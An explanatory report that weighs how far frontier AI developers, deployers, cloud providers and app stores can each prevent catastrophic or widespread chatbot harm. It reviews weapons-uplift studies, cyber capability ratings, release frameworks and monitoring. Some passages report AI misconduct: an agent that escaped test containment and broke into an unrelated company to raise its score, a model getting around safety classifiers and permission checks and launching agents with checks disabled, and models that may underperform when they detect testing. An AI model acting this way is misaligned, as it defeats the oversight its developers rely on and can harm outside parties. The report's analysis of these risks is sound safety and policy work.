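# Who should prevent catastrophic harm from chatbots: AI developers or the platforms that distribute them

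## The companies between an AI model and its users

A chatbot is a computer program that answers in ordinary language. Its answers come from a language model, a system that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose models, and they are usually called frontier developers. Many people reach a model through an app from a store, on another company's operating system, and the model may run in a third company's data centre. App stores, operating systems, cloud providers and sites that host models for download are called ecosystem platforms because other companies depend on them to reach users or run models. If a chatbot could help somebody kill thousands of people, several of these companies might be able to step in beforehand, but it is far from settled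 which of them should.

In an early, low-stakes dispute over this question, Apple held up an update to Blix's email app, BlueMail, in late February 2023. The update added a feature that used OpenAI's ChatGPT to draft messages from the user's earlier emails and calendar. The Wall Street Journal, which saw the correspondence, reported on March 2 that Apple's reviewers thought the app might produce text unsuitable for children, and that it "does not appear to include content filtering at this time". They told Blix to either raise the age rating from 4+ to 17+ or add a filter. Ben Volach, Blix's co-founder, replied that the app already had a filter. He also complained that other apps with similar features had no age restriction, and that a 17+ label could deter new users. Google had accepted the Android version without asking for either change.

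Blix appealed, according to Morris's *Apple just blocked the update of a ChatGPT-powered app* (Fortune, 2023), and the dispute ended within days. By March 4, Apple had approved the update after Blix assured it that the app moderated content, according to Business Standard's *Moderation assurances from developers; Apple approves ChatGPT-driven app* (2023). The app kept its 4+ rating. Volach had claimed from the start that the app had a filter, so it is hard to tell from the published accounts whether Blix changed anything in the app between refusal and approval or only gave Apple an assurance.

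Jesus Diaz first reacted to the refusal with relief in Fast Company's *Apple pumps the brakes on artificial intelligence*. He thought generative AI had great creative promise but also "a huge potential for destruction", and that society needed a pause to work out how to regulate it. He also thought everyone had already learned from social media what happens when Silicon Valley is left to itself. "Someone with power needed to do something", he wrote, even if that meant an age label on an email app.

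Diaz then began to doubt Apple's motives. Lensa, an app that turned selfies into AI portraits, had a 4+ rating in the same store, although it could accidentally produce nude pictures of its female users. It had also earned tens of millions of dollars for its developer and for Apple. Diaz asked Apple about the rating twice and got no explanation. He suggested that Apple, like the rest of the industry, might tolerate anything that brought in money, but he remained undecided.

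The Lensa comparison is fair, but it doesn't establish a motive. Phillip Shoemaker, who ran Apple's app review until 2016, gave the Journal a more ordinary explanation: hundreds of people review apps, some work faster than others, and the store often applies a new policy unevenly at first. Blix had reasons to suspect hostility. It had sued Apple under antitrust law in 2019, after Apple removed BlueMail from its Mac store, and a federal judge had dismissed the case. None of these explanations rules out the others. But carelessness and greed both make a store less reliable as a safety check, because either can let a harmful app through.

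A more basic problem with Diaz's relief is that he feared destruction on a large scale, while the measure he welcomed, a 17+ label, was about children seeing rude or sexual text. The label does nothing to stop an adult who wants to build a weapon. Still, his column raises the two questions that matter here: whether the companies that build these systems take enough care before releasing them, and, if they don't, whether platform owners should make up for it.

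### One message and the companies that handle it

Both questions depend on what each company can do. Suppose a BlueMail user opens an email from her landlord on an iPhone and asks the app to draft a reply.

Apple's role begins before a user types anything. Its App Store approves the app, gives it an age rating, and can later reject an update or remove the app. The phone's parental controls use this rating. In Apple's *Age ratings*, 4+ means that an app contains "no objectionable material". But reviewers judge an app from a test version, and the store has no part in a user's conversations after the app is installed. The operating system remains involved because it runs the app and enforces any limits a parent has set, but it ordinarily sends the app's encrypted traffic to the network without reading it.

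The next company is Blix, the deployer. A deployer builds a product on a model, either its own or, as here, another company's. Blix's software gathers the earlier emails, adds instructions, and sends everything to the model Blix has chosen. BlueMail's *GemAI Generative Email* advertises a customised ChatGPT "pipeline" with content moderation. A deployer exercises its control through this pipeline, where it can decline a request before it reaches the model, check the draft on the way back, or confine the feature to email. It also knows what the feature is for better than anyone further up the chain.

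The request travels from the app to a data centre. The deployer may buy access to the model directly from its developer or through a cloud company. Inbox Zero, another email assistant, sends users' email to Anthropic through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting access to models, according to its *Privacy Policy*. A cloud provider controls the machines and the customer's account, so it can cut off a deployer, but it has less control over how the model answers any one question. Inbox Zero's policy also allows data sent through the API (the channel by which one program makes requests of another) to be stored for up to 30 days so that it can be checked for abuse. This storage matters for prevention because a company can investigate a pattern of misuse only if it still has the records.

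OpenAI, the company furthest from the user, has made the decisions with the widest effects. It chose what to train the model on, which requests to train it to refuse, what further checks to run on inputs and outputs, and when to release it. It can also suspend Blix's access. But it often cannot tell who is making a request, because that person is Blix's customer, not OpenAI's.

The draft then comes back down the same route, the user edits it, and the landlord receives it without having had any say in how it was produced. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a paper by legal scholars at Queen Mary University of London, describes a chain that runs from developer to deployer to user to "recipient", the person who, like the landlord, experiences what the AI did. Its main point is that knowledge is divided along this chain. Developers know how their models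 tend to fail but not how people will use them. Deployers adapt the model to the setting where harm would occur, but they are often smaller and less technically capable. Users know their own purposes best but may never hear about failures that someone upstream has already found. Some of these gaps exist because companies choose to keep what they know confidential. Others exist because a risk can arise from the way two companies' components interact, so it isn't there to find until someone combines them.

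Microsoft, which sells cloud services and AI products, funded that research. The proposal is hard to see as a favour to Microsoft, because it would give regulators more power over such suppliers. A more practical limitation is that the four-part chain does not include app stores as a separate category, although a store can keep a product away from most iPhone users without changing the model.

The companies filling these roles can also change within one app. BlueMail's *What is GemAI Hub?* explains that when an iPhone user asks for a batch of drafts at once, the app generates them with Apple's own models on the phone, and that cloud AI is optional. In that mode, OpenAI and the cloud provider are not involved, and Apple is the model's developer as well as the owner of the operating system and the app store. Google likewise trains models and runs an app store. "Developer" and "platform" are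 therefore roles that one company can hold at the same time, which complicates any scheme in which platforms police developers.

Age ratings apply to the product rather than the model inside it. In June 2026, the store listing for BlueMail's email app, *Blue Mail*, still advertised ChatGPT and carried a 4+ rating. OpenAI's ChatGPT app was rated 13+ in the same store, with a note that some content might warrant a higher rating and that the developer managed access to it through controls inside the app. The difference may be sensible, because a tool for drafting email invites fewer strange requests than an open-ended chatbot. But both ratings depend on controls run by a company other than the store's operator.

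Laws differ in how they use "deploy" and "deployer". Reed and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act uses "deployer" for the organisation that puts an AI system to use, which they call the user. In California's main AI safety statute, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to others, so under that statute OpenAI deploys its models. In this report, "deployer" always means a company that, like Blix, builds a product on a model.

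### How large a harm has to be

An unsuitable email draft from BlueMail would be, at worst, a mild individual harm. Individual harm means serious injury to one user or victim, such as a suicide after long conversations with a chatbot or a sexual deepfake of a real person, even if the same thing happens to many people separately. Catastrophic harm means mass death or damage in the billions of dollars, though definitions differ on the exact threshold.

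California's legislature set the bar fairly low in SB 53, a law of September 2025 that makes large frontier developers publish how they manage catastrophic risk. In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, such a risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must come from a frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model. The model must "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. All of this must arise from a single incident, in which the model does at least one of the following:

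- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The legislature also excluded any risk from information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model.

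These conditions exclude some serious harms. A thousand suicides after a thousand separate conversations would not qualify, even if the model clearly played a part in them, because they are not one incident. A billion-dollar cyberattack in which human criminals closely supervised the model at every step would also seem not to qualify, because the clause on cyberattacks requires the absence of meaningful oversight and the clause on expert help covers only weapons.

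*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold far higher. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. The 272 participants rated harms on a five-step scale. The top step, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. The scale was also applied to slow processes such as unemployment and environmental damage, which a single-incident rule would miss.

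| | SB 53 | Saeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than 1 million dead |
| Money | More than $1 billion | More than $100 billion |
| Single incident required | Yes | No |
| Intangible harm counts | No | Yes |

The study's threshold for catastrophe is 20,000 times higher than the statute's when harm is counted in people, but only 100 times higher when it is counted in money. A chemical attack that killed 60 people would be a catastrophe under the California statute but "substantial" (1 to 99 casualties) on the study's Delphi scale. Saeri and colleagues took the scale from existing frameworks because they needed one that covered very different harms, and they concede that its markers for those harms may not be equivalent. Neither definition is wrong, but a probability of "catastrophe" under one can't be used as the probability under the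 other.

The scale of the harm also changes what a safeguard has to achieve. An age rating mostly succeeds if it keeps most children away from an unsuitable app. A safeguard against mass killing has to stop the rare user who is both willing and able to carry it out, and stopping most other users does little good if that person gets through.

### Duty, liability and blame

When people call a company "responsible" for a chatbot, they may mean any of three things. A prevention duty is an obligation to stop harm before it happens, for instance by testing a model or running a filter. Liability is a legal obligation to pay for harm afterwards. Moral blame can apply even when no law does, and it depends on what the company knew, what it could have done, and whether it had a reasonable excuse.

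Breaching a duty to prevent harm, owing compensation and deserving blame do not always go together. If the law requires deployers to filter a model's output, a deployer that switches its filter off to save money has breached its duty, but it owes no victim anything if nothing goes wrong. A legislature could also make a developer pay for an injury its model caused even if no reasonable test would have revealed the risk, on the ground that whoever profits from a product should bear its costs. Few people would think that developer had behaved badly. Diaz's suspicion about Lensa concerns only blame. He thought that Apple, which boasts of a clean store, should not ignore problems with an app when it is lucrative, but he cited no law that Apple had broken and no victim to whom it owed money.

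Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate how responsible each kind of organization was for dealing with each risk. Developers of general-purpose models ranked near the top, together with governments and other governance bodies. The rating combined obligation (how far an organization should take the lead), capability (whether it has the skills and resources) and causal influence (how far it contributes to the harm). It is a reasonable guide to whom experts would turn to, but it is less useful for drafting a law, because a high score might mean that a company caused the problem or merely that it would be good at fixing it.

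Reed and colleagues argue that moral responsibility is spread among the companies in the chain, and that putting the whole regulatory burden on one of them would make it answer for things it neither knew about nor controlled. They would keep the main burden on the regulated business that uses the AI, and add obligations for its suppliers according to what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. That test is hard to apply to an app store. Apple contributed nothing to the text that ChatGPT wrote for BlueMail and knew little about it, but it could keep BlueMail's update off every iPhone, and did so for about a week.

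## How a chatbot could contribute to a catastrophe, and where it could be stopped

Apple could keep an email feature off every iPhone without knowing how the model behind it worked. Whether that power could help prevent a catastrophe depends on how a chatbot contributes to it. A person might use a model's help to make a biological or chemical weapon, or to attack computer systems. A model working as an agent might attack outside systems without being asked. A chatbot with a billion users can also harm very many of them separately in the same way, causing large total harm without any single disaster.

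### Biological and chemical weapons

Someone who wants to kill with a pathogen or a poison has to choose one, learn how to make it, obtain materials and equipment, do the laboratory work, and then release enough of it to cause harm. A chatbot can help the person choose and learn, and can suggest why an experiment failed, but it can't supply the materials or do the laboratory work. Researchers therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than with other tools, such as a search engine.

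The models do very well in written tests. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether beginners can draw on that knowledge by giving 57 novices difficult questions and computer-based design problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had attempted four of the eight sets of tasks without chatbots, and the novices with chatbots beat them on three. Most participants (89.6%) reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The sample was small, though, with only ten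 people doing the written and multiple-choice tasks, and the study didn't test whether participants could make anything.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the question in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use chatbots and the internet, and 76 the internet alone. Over eight weeks the participants worked alone on five tasks that model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the staff who scored the samples did not know which group had produced them. The researchers used models without safety classifiers, the separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. The Frontier Model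 Forum, an industry group, helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design.

Only 4 of the 77 chatbot users (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 others (6.6%). Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. The models also frequently gave participants incorrect genetic sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching.

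But so few people finished that the main comparison is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with chatbots to the rate without them runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with chatbots cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without chatbots and 40.4% with them. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they estimate that a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

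The secondary results suggest that chatbots helped modestly. Chatbot users succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, P = 0.059), and for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of chatbot users reached the step. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that chatbot users did 1.42 times as well on a typical task, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

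The trial cannot establish what 2026 models can do. Its participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025 and got access to GPT-5 only in the last weeks. It tested beginners, whereas a trained biologist is better able to check a model's advice. On the other hand, participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate.

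Anthropic's judgement about its newer models is more worrying. Its published safety framework, which sets out the tests and safeguards a model needs before release, has two capability thresholds for these weapons. A model has reached CB-1 if it could "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon", according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the company's tests of that model. A model has reached CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out on September 22, treats that model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

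Anthropic based the second half of that finding on weaknesses that Opus 5.5 shares with Mythos 5.1. It had reached the same conclusion about Mythos "with some uncertainty", and MCNAIR, in an independent review of the public evidence, pointed out that this conclusion depends on evaluations that take a lot of human labour. The CB-1 finding is compatible with the laboratory trial because it concerns later models and people with some technical background. It is also a company's judgement about what a model could do, whereas Hong and colleagues counted how many people succeeded.

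Even a large uplift would not raise the danger in proportion, because the other obstacles would remain. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. If they are right, that increase would still matter a great deal for an outbreak that could kill millions.

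The developer has the most chances to interrupt this path. It can train the model to refuse, filter requests and answers, and reserve a less restricted version for customers it has vetted. Anthropic, for example, offers a single model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1, but only vetted people and organizations can directly use Mythos 5.1, which has looser biological safeguards.

A person whose request is blocked can reword it and try again. If a classifier blocks 99% of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 versions has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). But that many blocked requests from one person are also a strong warning, if somebody reviews the records. When the requests come through a deployer's app, only the deployer may be able to link them to one person.

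Stricter filters also stop legitimate work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic changed the model in August 2026 to block about 85% fewer biology requests, in order to reduce false alarms. Anthropic continued to bar dual-use work, which can serve both research and weapons, in fields such as virology and toxicology.

A cloud provider can close a customer's account, but it will seldom know that one of that customer's users is planning an attack. An app store knows even less, and an attacker can reach the chatbot through a website instead. Outside the AI industry, companies that sell laboratory materials can check who is ordering them and refuse a sale, whether or not the buyer has consulted a chatbot.

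### Cyberattacks

An attacker has to find a weakness in a computer system, write software that exploits it, get in, and stay long enough to steal, extort or destroy. All of this happens on computers, so a model can help at every step, and a beginner isn't held back by a lack of laboratory skills. To count as a catastrophe, the attack would also have to spread widely or hit something many people depend on, such as a power grid.

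AI companies' own security analyses indicate that malicious actors and groups associated with states already use AI tools to help with attacks, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). These findings don't establish how many of the attacks would have failed without AI.

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. It said it would limit access to the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI applied its own threshold, and the rating describes what the model can do rather than an actual attack. OpenAI might gain from advertising a powerful product, but it also loses sales when a rating obliges it to restrict one, so self-interest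 alone doesn't suggest that the rating is too high or too low.

Anthropic's results for Opus 5.5 are less alarming, but they show how much depends on the safeguards around a model. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in its system card, though Anthropic found no indication that it could develop novel offensive capabilities. When Anthropic tested it as an agent without the extra safeguards that customers encounter, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often of the models compared and helped most readily with legitimate and ambiguous security work. In the product, Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8 (Help Net Security, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI*, 2026).

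Developers have difficulty telling an engineer who wants to repair a weakness from an attacker who wants to exploit it, because both ask much the same question. Anthropic lets all users of Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, and it plans to give verified security professionals broader access to Opus 5.5. Verification lets a developer judge the person instead of the request, which makes sense when the request is ambiguous, but it is only as reliable as the check on the person's identity and purpose.

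A deployer can narrow its product so that it does not do security work. A cloud provider has more power here than in biology, because an attacker may run the attack from rented machines, and the provider can notice strange traffic and shut the machines down. It has less power over access to the model, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Opus 5.5, and a customer cut off by one could apply to another unless they shared what they knew. The maker of the vulnerable software, who can fix it, and the target, who can detect the intrusion, have the last chance to stop an attack. An app store has almost no part in this.

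### Agents that act on outside systems

An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task with little supervision. It could do harm while pursuing an ordinary goal that someone gave it, so a filter for malicious requests may not flag the request. To do serious damage, it needs access to outside systems, enough skill to use or extend that access, and enough time before anyone stops it.

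The incidents of summer 2026 have already shown this on a limited scale. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) summarises one in which an agent in a cybersecurity test escaped its containment and broke into an unrelated company to improve its score. It took roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. Nobody could have approved each one, so a safeguard has to be automatic or limit the agent's access from the start.

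After the disclosures about such incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low". While monitoring Mythos 5.1, the company also caught it getting around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and occasionally starting further agents with those checks disabled. Anthropic found this in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task. That apparent motive is reassuring, but a rate just under 0.01% would still produce nearly 100 cases in every million outputs.

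In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic describes this later model as much less likely than recent models to exceed its limits or take actions that are hard to reverse. However, Bengio and colleagues warn that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so good behaviour in tests of this kind may not carry over.

The developer can confine an agent to a sandbox, a closed environment with limited outside access, and can stop a training run or test that goes wrong. Anthropic has added a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before they take effect, according to Help Net Security. A deployer decides which passwords and tools its agent gets and which actions need a person's approval. A cloud provider can cut a machine off from the network. The target of an attack can block the agent's access if it notices the intrusion in time.

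Much of the danger may arise before a product exists. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that, for most kinds of misalignment it considers, catastrophic harm is less likely to come from customers' use of the company's models than from use inside Anthropic. If so, app stores and deployers are not involved where the risk is highest, and the developer would have to police itself, perhaps with help from whoever supplies its computers.

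### How far to believe in the catastrophic paths

None of this evidence shows a mass killing or a billion-dollar loss. Some researchers also think the debate focuses too much on the models. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that safeguards inside a model are a weak defence because the model lacks context. A request for a persuasive email may come from a marketing department or a fraudster, and the wording may not show which. They would put the main defences downstream, for example in software that scans incoming email.

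The sceptics' argument is strongest for cyberattacks, where defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses first. It is weaker for a new pathogen, because people could die while laboratories were still developing a vaccine. The trial by Hong and colleagues also supports the sceptics, since access to an expert-level model did not turn many beginners into competent virologists. But that result covers only beginners using 2025 models. There are fewer trained people, but they start much closer to the goal, so a smaller uplift might matter more. The sceptics are right that nobody has publicly demonstrated a chatbot-assisted catastrophe from start to finish, but that does not show that the newest models add nothing.

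### Individual harm across a billion users

A chatbot can hurt an individual without anyone having a weapon or a plan to cause harm. A person in distress may talk to it, perhaps for hours, and its replies may reinforce a delusion or fail to direct the person to help. Families have gone to court over deaths that followed such conversations. Many people are at risk because chatbots have so many users.

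In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Dataconomy (2025) put the number of weekly users at more than 800 million, which gives:

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week

A year later, Hilbert used a figure of 900 million weekly users. If the share has stayed the same, that would be 1.35 million people, or 1.5 million with a billion users. Hilbert himself calculated 630,000 people from another of OpenAI's 2025 estimates, that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The two groups overlap, so adding them together would count some people twice.

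These counts also don't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed, since many would have been suicidal without it and a conversation may have helped some of them. The same person may also appear in the count week after week. OpenAI warns that small changes in its method can change the estimates a lot because the conversations are so rare, and it compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If such a test is right 99% of the time, among a million people it finds 99 of the 100 who are ill and wrongly flags about 10,000 who are not. People planning a mass killing are presumably much rarer than people thinking of suicide, so a classifier that looks for them would raise even more false alarms for each person it correctly flags.

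Even an imperfect safeguard is worth having here, because each better reply may help somebody. OpenAI estimated that its changes in 2025 led to 65% fewer replies that fell short of its standards in conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI set those standards and measured the results itself, and the clinicians who rated replies for it agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Still, an improvement of roughly that size would affect a very large number of conversations.

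OpenAI has also acknowledged that its safeguards can break down in long conversations, and that its classifiers sometimes let through material they should block because they rate it as less serious than it is. More recently, it has worked on recognising danger that becomes clear only as a conversation develops. That work covers self-harm and harm to others, and the company may try similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

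A deployer can do a lot about this kind of harm, especially if it sells a companion chatbot and chooses the character's manner, the intended audience and when a conversation should end. App stores can also help more here than they can with weapons, because parents can act on age ratings, but those ratings don't help suicidal adults. A cloud provider can suspend a reckless deployer, but it can do little about a particular conversation. Relatives and doctors may be able to help the person, but they often don't know about the chats.

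### Who can see the danger and who can stop it

Outside bodies can act only on what they know, and companies disclose little voluntarily. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves. Independent evaluators learn more. METR and Frontier Design tested Anthropic's Opus 5.5 before its release, but the company still decided whether to release it.

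The table covers models that run on computers controlled by a developer or a cloud provider. Anyone can copy the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Someone who downloads one and runs it at home can remove its safeguards, and then only the outside bodies in the last column can still intervene. The entries describe what each party can do, whether or not it does so now.

| Path | Developer | Deployer | Cloud provider | App store | Outside bodies |
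|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapon | **Sees** requests, but not always who makes them. **Can** refuse, vet users and suspend accounts | **Sees** its own users' requests. **Can** filter them and report a pattern | **Sees** the customer, seldom the purpose. **Can** close the account | **Sees** almost nothing. **Can** remove an app, but not a website | Suppliers **see** orders for materials and **can** refuse them |
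| Cyberattack | **Sees** requests, but struggles to tell attack from defence. **Can** restrict or reroute them | **Sees** how people use its product. **Can** exclude security work | **Sees** unusual traffic from its machines. **Can** switch them off | **Sees** almost nothing. **Can** do very little | Targets **see** intrusions and **can** block them; software makers **can** repair weaknesses |
| Agent acting on outside systems | **Sees** the agent's actions if it monitors them. **Can** confine the agent or stop it | **Sees** the tools it has connected. **Can** limit access and require approval | **Sees** network activity. **Can** isolate a machine | **Sees** nothing of agents in a data centre. **Can** do very little | Targets **see** intrusions, perhaps late, and **can** close the way in |
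| Repeated individual harm | **Sees** conversations on its own service. **Can** change the model's replies for everyone | **Sees** conversations in its app. **Can** change the design and limit who uses it | **Sees** little of any one conversation. **Can** suspend a deployer | **Sees** complaints and age settings. **Can** restrict children's access or remove the app | Relatives and doctors **see** the person, rarely the chats, and **can** offer help |

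## How developers decide to release a model, and where the decision fails

A frontier developer makes its most important safety choices before customers see the model, largely under its own safety framework. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity on September 1, 2026, is a good example of this process because OpenAI published a fair amount about the model while still deciding what to do with it.

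### From the first test to the customer

OpenAI assessed Astra under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which is meant to prevent "severe harm". OpenAI defines this as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That is far above the threshold in California's SB 53 (more than 50 people or $1 billion), although OpenAI notes that its other safety work covers smaller harms. Anthropic gives no figure, but the July 8 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) refers to the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems".

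OpenAI starts with automated capability tests, and decides in advance which score would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. If it wants more evidence, it can ask experts to probe the model by hand or commission longer studies, including laboratory trials. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses and has the best available tools, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. Even so, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. A model might also score below its ability if it detects that it is being tested. In that case, OpenAI's policy is to find a way around the problem or assume the model is more capable than the tests showed.

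Staff then compare the results with capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two for each type of danger. A model at High could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and a model at Critical could open new ones. For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. On August 7, OpenAI concluded from preliminary tests that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

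Words like "many" and "well-defended" leave a lot to judgement. Anthropic has tried to be more exact about one of its thresholds, for models that automate AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably include the automation of AI research. The company has revised this definition twice since February 2026, and it admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

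Once a model reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. At Critical, it must also have them during development, and its rule is to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate ones. Staff list how the harm could happen, match each way with a safeguard, measure how well the safeguard works, and estimate the remaining risk. The safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI gives no figure for what is sufficient. It would like to rely on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The company called these an "aspirational north star" in a statement that appears in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, and acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power.

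Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the two can differ widely. For a model at CB-2, the higher of its two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic recommends that the developer be able to argue strongly that even well-funded attackers could not misuse or steal it. That would probably require security close to SL4, a demanding level on a scale from the research organisation RAND. For itself, Anthropic promises to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of request. It expects to meet its own recommendation at the lower threshold, CB-1, but does not say this about CB-2.

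Next, somebody has to approve the release, and outsiders have no vote at either OpenAI or Anthropic. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI and Microsoft have also run a joint safety board. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer approve periodic risk reports and the decisions that depend on them, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If their case rests heavily on the danger that other companies' models already pose, the board and the trust must approve it too.

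Developers often release a powerful model in stages. *AISN #77*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", at the US government's request, and released it to the public on July 9, 2026. AFP reported that OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on September 3, less than four weeks after its first warning about the model. The restriction on Astra's cyber features was part of this staged approach.

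The last safeguard is monitoring, which OpenAI now also applies to much of its internal work. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it writes and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, they should pause the work. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. OpenAI has since built a control that halts further output within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The agent in the incident that Hilbert summarises averaged one action every 22 seconds, so it could take about 80 more actions while staff spent 30 minutes assessing an alarm.

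### If a rival releases first

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written policies on what happens to their safeguards if a competitor is less careful. If OpenAI confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection, it may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first find that this "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and it must announce the change. It also promises to "keep our safeguards at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

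Two developers with this rule could not keep weakening their safeguards indefinitely in response to each other, because the rule would not allow the less protective one to go lower. But one reckless company without such a rule could let others weaken their safeguards a great deal. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 9 out of 10 and the other company's scored 2, OpenAI could in principle go down to 3, provided it judged that overall risk would hardly rise. That judgement might be right, since attackers could already use the other model. Still, a second poorly protected model gives them another tool, perhaps a better one, and the company making this judgement stands to gain from it.

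In version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The commitment applied regardless of what other developers did. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without this pledge. It now makes recommendations for the industry but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

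Anthropic still makes two narrower promises in an appendix. If it has a "highly capable" model and is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will delay the model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". It will also delay the model if it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make such an argument and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. But "highly capable" refers only to models that cross the threshold for automating AI research, so the ability to stand in for a world-leading weapons specialist would not by itself trigger either promise. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that doesn't commit it to pausing.

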